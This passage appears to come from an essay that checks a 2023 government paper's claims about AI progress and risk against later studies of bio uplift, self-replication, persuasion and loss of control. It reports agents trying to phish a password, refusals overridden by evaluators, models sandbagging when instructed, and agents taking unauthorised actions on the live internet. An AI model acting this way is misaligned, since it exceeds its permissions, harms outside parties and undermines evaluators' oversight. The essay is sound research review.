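These studies measure different things, so the table doesn't prove that progress has sped up. Predicting text, for example, is a narrower task than the mix of skills that benchmarks test. But views about what drives progress have changed. In 2024, Ho and colleagues concluded that extra compute had contributed even more than better algorithms. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years, although he still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan has access to Anthropic's own records, which outside researchers can't see, but they cover only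 one company.

### Gains after training

The other unpublished source was a forthcoming paper by Tom Davidson and two others about improvements that developers make to a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or better instructions. The UK government cited it to support the claim that these could significantly improve performance in particular areas at a small fraction of the original training cost.

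*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), published that December, reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and new training data. It compares them by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain on the same test. Most of the improvements were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

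This supports what the drafters wrote, and they were right to limit the claim to particular areas, because a tool that improves results on one test as much as five times the compute would may not help on another. The paper also relied on other people's experiments and included no new ones. And a technique that costs little to develop can be expensive to use. For example, a developer who has a model write 100 answers and picks the best one pays for all 100.

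Improvements of this kind became more important than the main paper suggested. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the best score on the Epoch AI index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The drafters had seen an early form of the idea, since they noted that asking a model to think "step by step" made it better at maths and logic. But the "less than 1%" figure from 2023 may not apply to the training of reasoning models.

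### When AI might match people

The UK government treated the timing of human-level AI as an open question and gave evidence for both sides. On one side, it cited "some surveys" of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw more than a 10% chance of it by 2035. The respondent numbers and response rates in note 100 imply that the three surveys went to about 2,000, 1,500 and 4,300 people, at least four in five of whom didn't reply. People who find the subject exciting may be more likely to answer. The drafters reported that the researchers behind two of the surveys had looked for such a bias and found no significant sign of it, but added that there might be other, unmeasured biases.

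This evidence has two other weaknesses. All three surveys date from 2022 or earlier, so none of the respondents had seen GPT-4, and the drafters wrote that recent progress had surprised the experts. Reporting only the date for a 10% chance also makes human-level AI sound close. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2035 thinks there is a 90% chance it will take longer. A 10% chance is worth knowing about for a government planning against risks, but the drafters should also have given the date for a 50% chance.

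The drafters also wrote that forecasts based on computing costs and research spending "sometimes" gave more than 10% by 2035. Their only source was an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the state of the arguments and expert opinion, so readers have to find the forecasts through that essay.

On the other side, the paper says that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match general human performance within twenty years, and did not agree that it was a concern. These are two separate claims about what a majority might believe. Note 102 supports them with a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, and an essay in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "not as imminent as you might think". The essay shows only what Marcus believed, and the survey can show at most what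 people in one field believed, which may differ from views of AGI in robotics or computer vision. It is also unclear who the "other" researchers are. They could easily include the people in note 100, since someone can give a 10% chance by 2035 and still expect to wait more than twenty years.

So the sources are too thin to support "if not most". The part about dates may still have been true, and a more recent poll gives it some support. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047. Both dates are later than 2043,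 when the twenty years in the 2023 paper end, although the milestone isn't identical to that paper's and the experts are a different group.

It is unclear how far to trust such answers. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

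This fits the drafters' remark that the pace of progress had surprised forecasters, and it is a reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late. It isn't proof, because Todd scored predictions about test results and revenue over a year or two, and a forecaster can be wrong about those but right about how long AI will take to master every office job. The drafters also cited a history of past disappointments as evidence that people had often predicted AI breakthroughs that never came. GO-Science's contributors gave answers ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never, and only the earliest had been ruled out by December 2026.

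## Do the sources support the paper's claims about risk?

The sources support cautious versions of the claims, which are mostly what the drafters wrote. But the early studies were small, and for some claims the drafters had little evidence beyond someone's opinion. Researchers have since run much better experiments on biological misuse and persuasion. A British government institute has also measured how well AI agents can copy themselves, but there is no comparable test for loss of control.

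### Biological misuse

The drafters wrote that models could give people tailored scientific advice, which someone might misuse. They added that "significant barriers" remained in the laboratory and that experts disagreed about how much danger AI added.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), one source on what chatbots would tell people, describes a classroom exercise. Students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens, outlined the work involved and suggested where a beginner could get help. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as anyone credibly identified a pandemic agent, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

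That claim goes well beyond what the exercise could show. The students asked questions but did no laboratory work, and no second group looked for the same information with a search engine.

The second group matters because the danger depends on "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with the tools they already had. Suppose 60% of novices with a chatbot can find a correct procedure. If 55% of similar novices can find it with a search engine, the chatbot has added five percentage points, but if only 10% can, it has added fifty. The exercise is compatible with either case because it included no comparison with web search, which is why the drafters' caveat about that omission was so important.

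The interviews for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, published just after the main paper, couldn't settle the experts' disagreement either. The experts disagreed partly about how far a beginner could get without AI, which nobody had measured.

The first controlled results came in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at RAND, had teams plan a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by less than one point on a ten-point scale, an increase that was not statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

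Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article for METR (2026). The researcher who wrote it went on to test whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

That trial is the best evidence so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five practical tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

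Two other studies involved only work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure.

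| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Write feasible laboratory instructions | Baseline | 4.7 times the odds |

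The last figure compares odds, not probabilities, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% of the AI group did. The institute doesn't give the actual percentages in its report.

AI clearly helped novices with written work. It helped much less in the lab, where only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. Because these numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests that AI helped modestly with those steps, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

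The way people used the models may partly explain the missing uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But this may be because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues also found no clear link between heavier use and success at cell culture.

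These experiments support the drafters' distinction between advice and laboratory work, and show that the prediction by Soice and colleagues was at least premature. According to METR, the trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also measured what novices can do without AI, giving researchers a baseline.

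The trial tested models from mid-2025, though, and the models available in December 2026 are considerably stronger. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It also provides little direct evidence on whether AI helps people who already have the skills. That will be harder to study because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

### Autonomous replication

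The drafters wrote that no existing AI system could copy itself and keep itself running without human help, but that agents could do some of the relevant tasks. They cited a study by ARC Evals, the group that became METR. The current version of the study is dated December 2023, but the drafters could have read an earlier one, because *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, already describes the agents and tasks. Paul Christiano, one of the main paper's reviewers, co-wrote the ARC Evals study.

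*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is about whether an AI system could make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something failed. The researchers did not require the system to steal its own weights, because they wanted the test to be useful even if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

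The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, a human overseer changed the refusal into an agreement and let the model continue. The researchers wanted to know what the agents could do, regardless of what they had been trained to refuse.

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
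| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the BBC's most-read articles | 1 of 4 |
| Each of the eight other tasks | 0 of 4 |

That makes nine successes in 48 attempts. The eight tasks that no agent completed included creating a usable Bitcoin wallet, setting up an open source language model on a rented server and tricking a student (who had agreed to take part) into giving away a password. One agent took more than a hundred actions on the password task. It researched a different person with the same name as the student, made an unconvincing login page and then got stuck in a loop on a web-hosting company's site.

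The drafters were right that no system could do it, at least as far as anyone had tested. Their statement about relevant tasks is true but a little generous, because looking up a fact or finding a password is part of almost any work on a computer. A reader who didn't look up the study could easily have imagined more impressive tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests couldn't rule out agents succeeding in the near future, particularly if developers fine-tuned the models or wrote better scaffolds.

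The agents did get much better. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the steps an AI system would need to take, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These tests differ from the 12 tasks of 2023, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the early 2023 model's low success rate is consistent with the earlier result.

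The institute still thought that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. They were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. A system would also have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time, assuming that failures were independent and it had one attempt. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

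### Persuasion

The drafters cited a proper experiment on whether AI can change people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. They tended to argue that side in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards moved the same way.

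The experiment had a comparison group, which the classroom exercise on pandemics lacked. But it measured opinions straight after a single session, on a subject many people probably don't feel strongly about. It showed that an assistant could influence people, but it couldn't show how long the influence would last or whether it would affect a vote.

The drafters claimed that messages aimed at individuals persuade better than messages aimed at groups, but they cited only Sam Altman's remarks in a news report (note 243). Later experiments that compared tailored AI messages with a single generic one have found that tailoring adds little persuasive effect.

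However, AI is very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

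AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were bad at telling when a partner had made things up. These findings are a better reason to worry about AI and disinformation than the one the drafters took from Altman.

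What happens outside experiments is much less clear. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The original conversations had lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for them. Few people would argue about politics with a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

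Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

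The most likely reason for the gap is that economic policy rarely comes up when people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with an email. Everyone in the 2023 experiment had to write about the disputed subject, which may be why a biased assistant had a visible effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. That seems right for people who use chatbots mainly for other things, but it's less reassuring about those who go to them for political advice. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close vote if a popular chatbot had that effect on everyone.

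*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement reaches people who weren't looking for it, which a chatbot rarely does. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is decent evidence against a very large effect, though a small or well-hidden one would be hard to detect.

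The drafters were right that AI can shift opinions, and the evidence for that is now far stronger than in 2023. Later evidence has seriously weakened their claim about tailored messages.

### Loss of control

The drafters reported that many experts thought a catastrophic loss of control very unlikely, and that some thought the whole subject a distraction from present harms. Their only source for the sceptics' views (notes 248 and 271) was an August 2023 *Scientific American* article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argued that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests and surveillance.

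That article gives two people's opinion that the subject is a distraction. It is a good source for that view but a poor one for what many experts thought about the likelihood, because it contains no survey or estimate.

On the other side, the drafters cited research papers, essays and the extinction statement, which vary widely in strength as evidence. The research papers reported things that had happened, although on a small scale. The statement was opinion, like the Bender and Hanna article, but its hundreds of signatories were at least evidence that many experts were worried.

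Better sceptical sources existed in 2023, including Lazar and colleagues' reply to the extinction statement. The Forecasting Research Institute had released results from a tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group was a representative sample, and many people would consider 3% alarming. But these were actual estimates from people on both sides of the argument, who had spent months trying to persuade one another. The drafters could also have cited Annex A for the views of experts the government had consulted.

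The drafters could also have used the ARC Evals study here. The agents it tested couldn't set up a server, so they were a long way from escaping human control. The researchers were also worried about AI, which often makes a sceptical finding more convincing than if it came from people who had already dismissed the problem.

There is still a reasonable case that the paper stated the dispute fairly. A delegate who read only the text would have learned that many experts thought the danger remote and that some objected to discussing it at all. A fair account doesn't need equal numbers of citations for each side, because people who think a danger is far-fetched seldom write research papers about it. The UK government had also been open about focusing on evidence for risks.

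This argument convincingly defends the text, but not the notes. They gave officials dozens of sources on the worry but only one on the doubts, a magazine article mostly about something else. Sceptics could reasonably have felt that the drafters had acknowledged their view without presenting their arguments. The drafters could have fixed this in an afternoon by adding three or four of the sources above.

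Neither side could cite much observed behaviour in 2023, but there is somewhat more now. The replication tests show rapid improvement in some of the abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some models could deliberately do badly in a test when told to, which might let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. As of December 2025, it had not detected a model doing this without being told to.

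Evidence on whether AI systems are disposed to act against human control is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a routine test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents may have gone too far in trying to solve the challenge, without aiming to escape control. Still, this happened on the live internet, whereas the unintended behaviour that worried the drafters in 2023 had mostly occurred in the laboratory.
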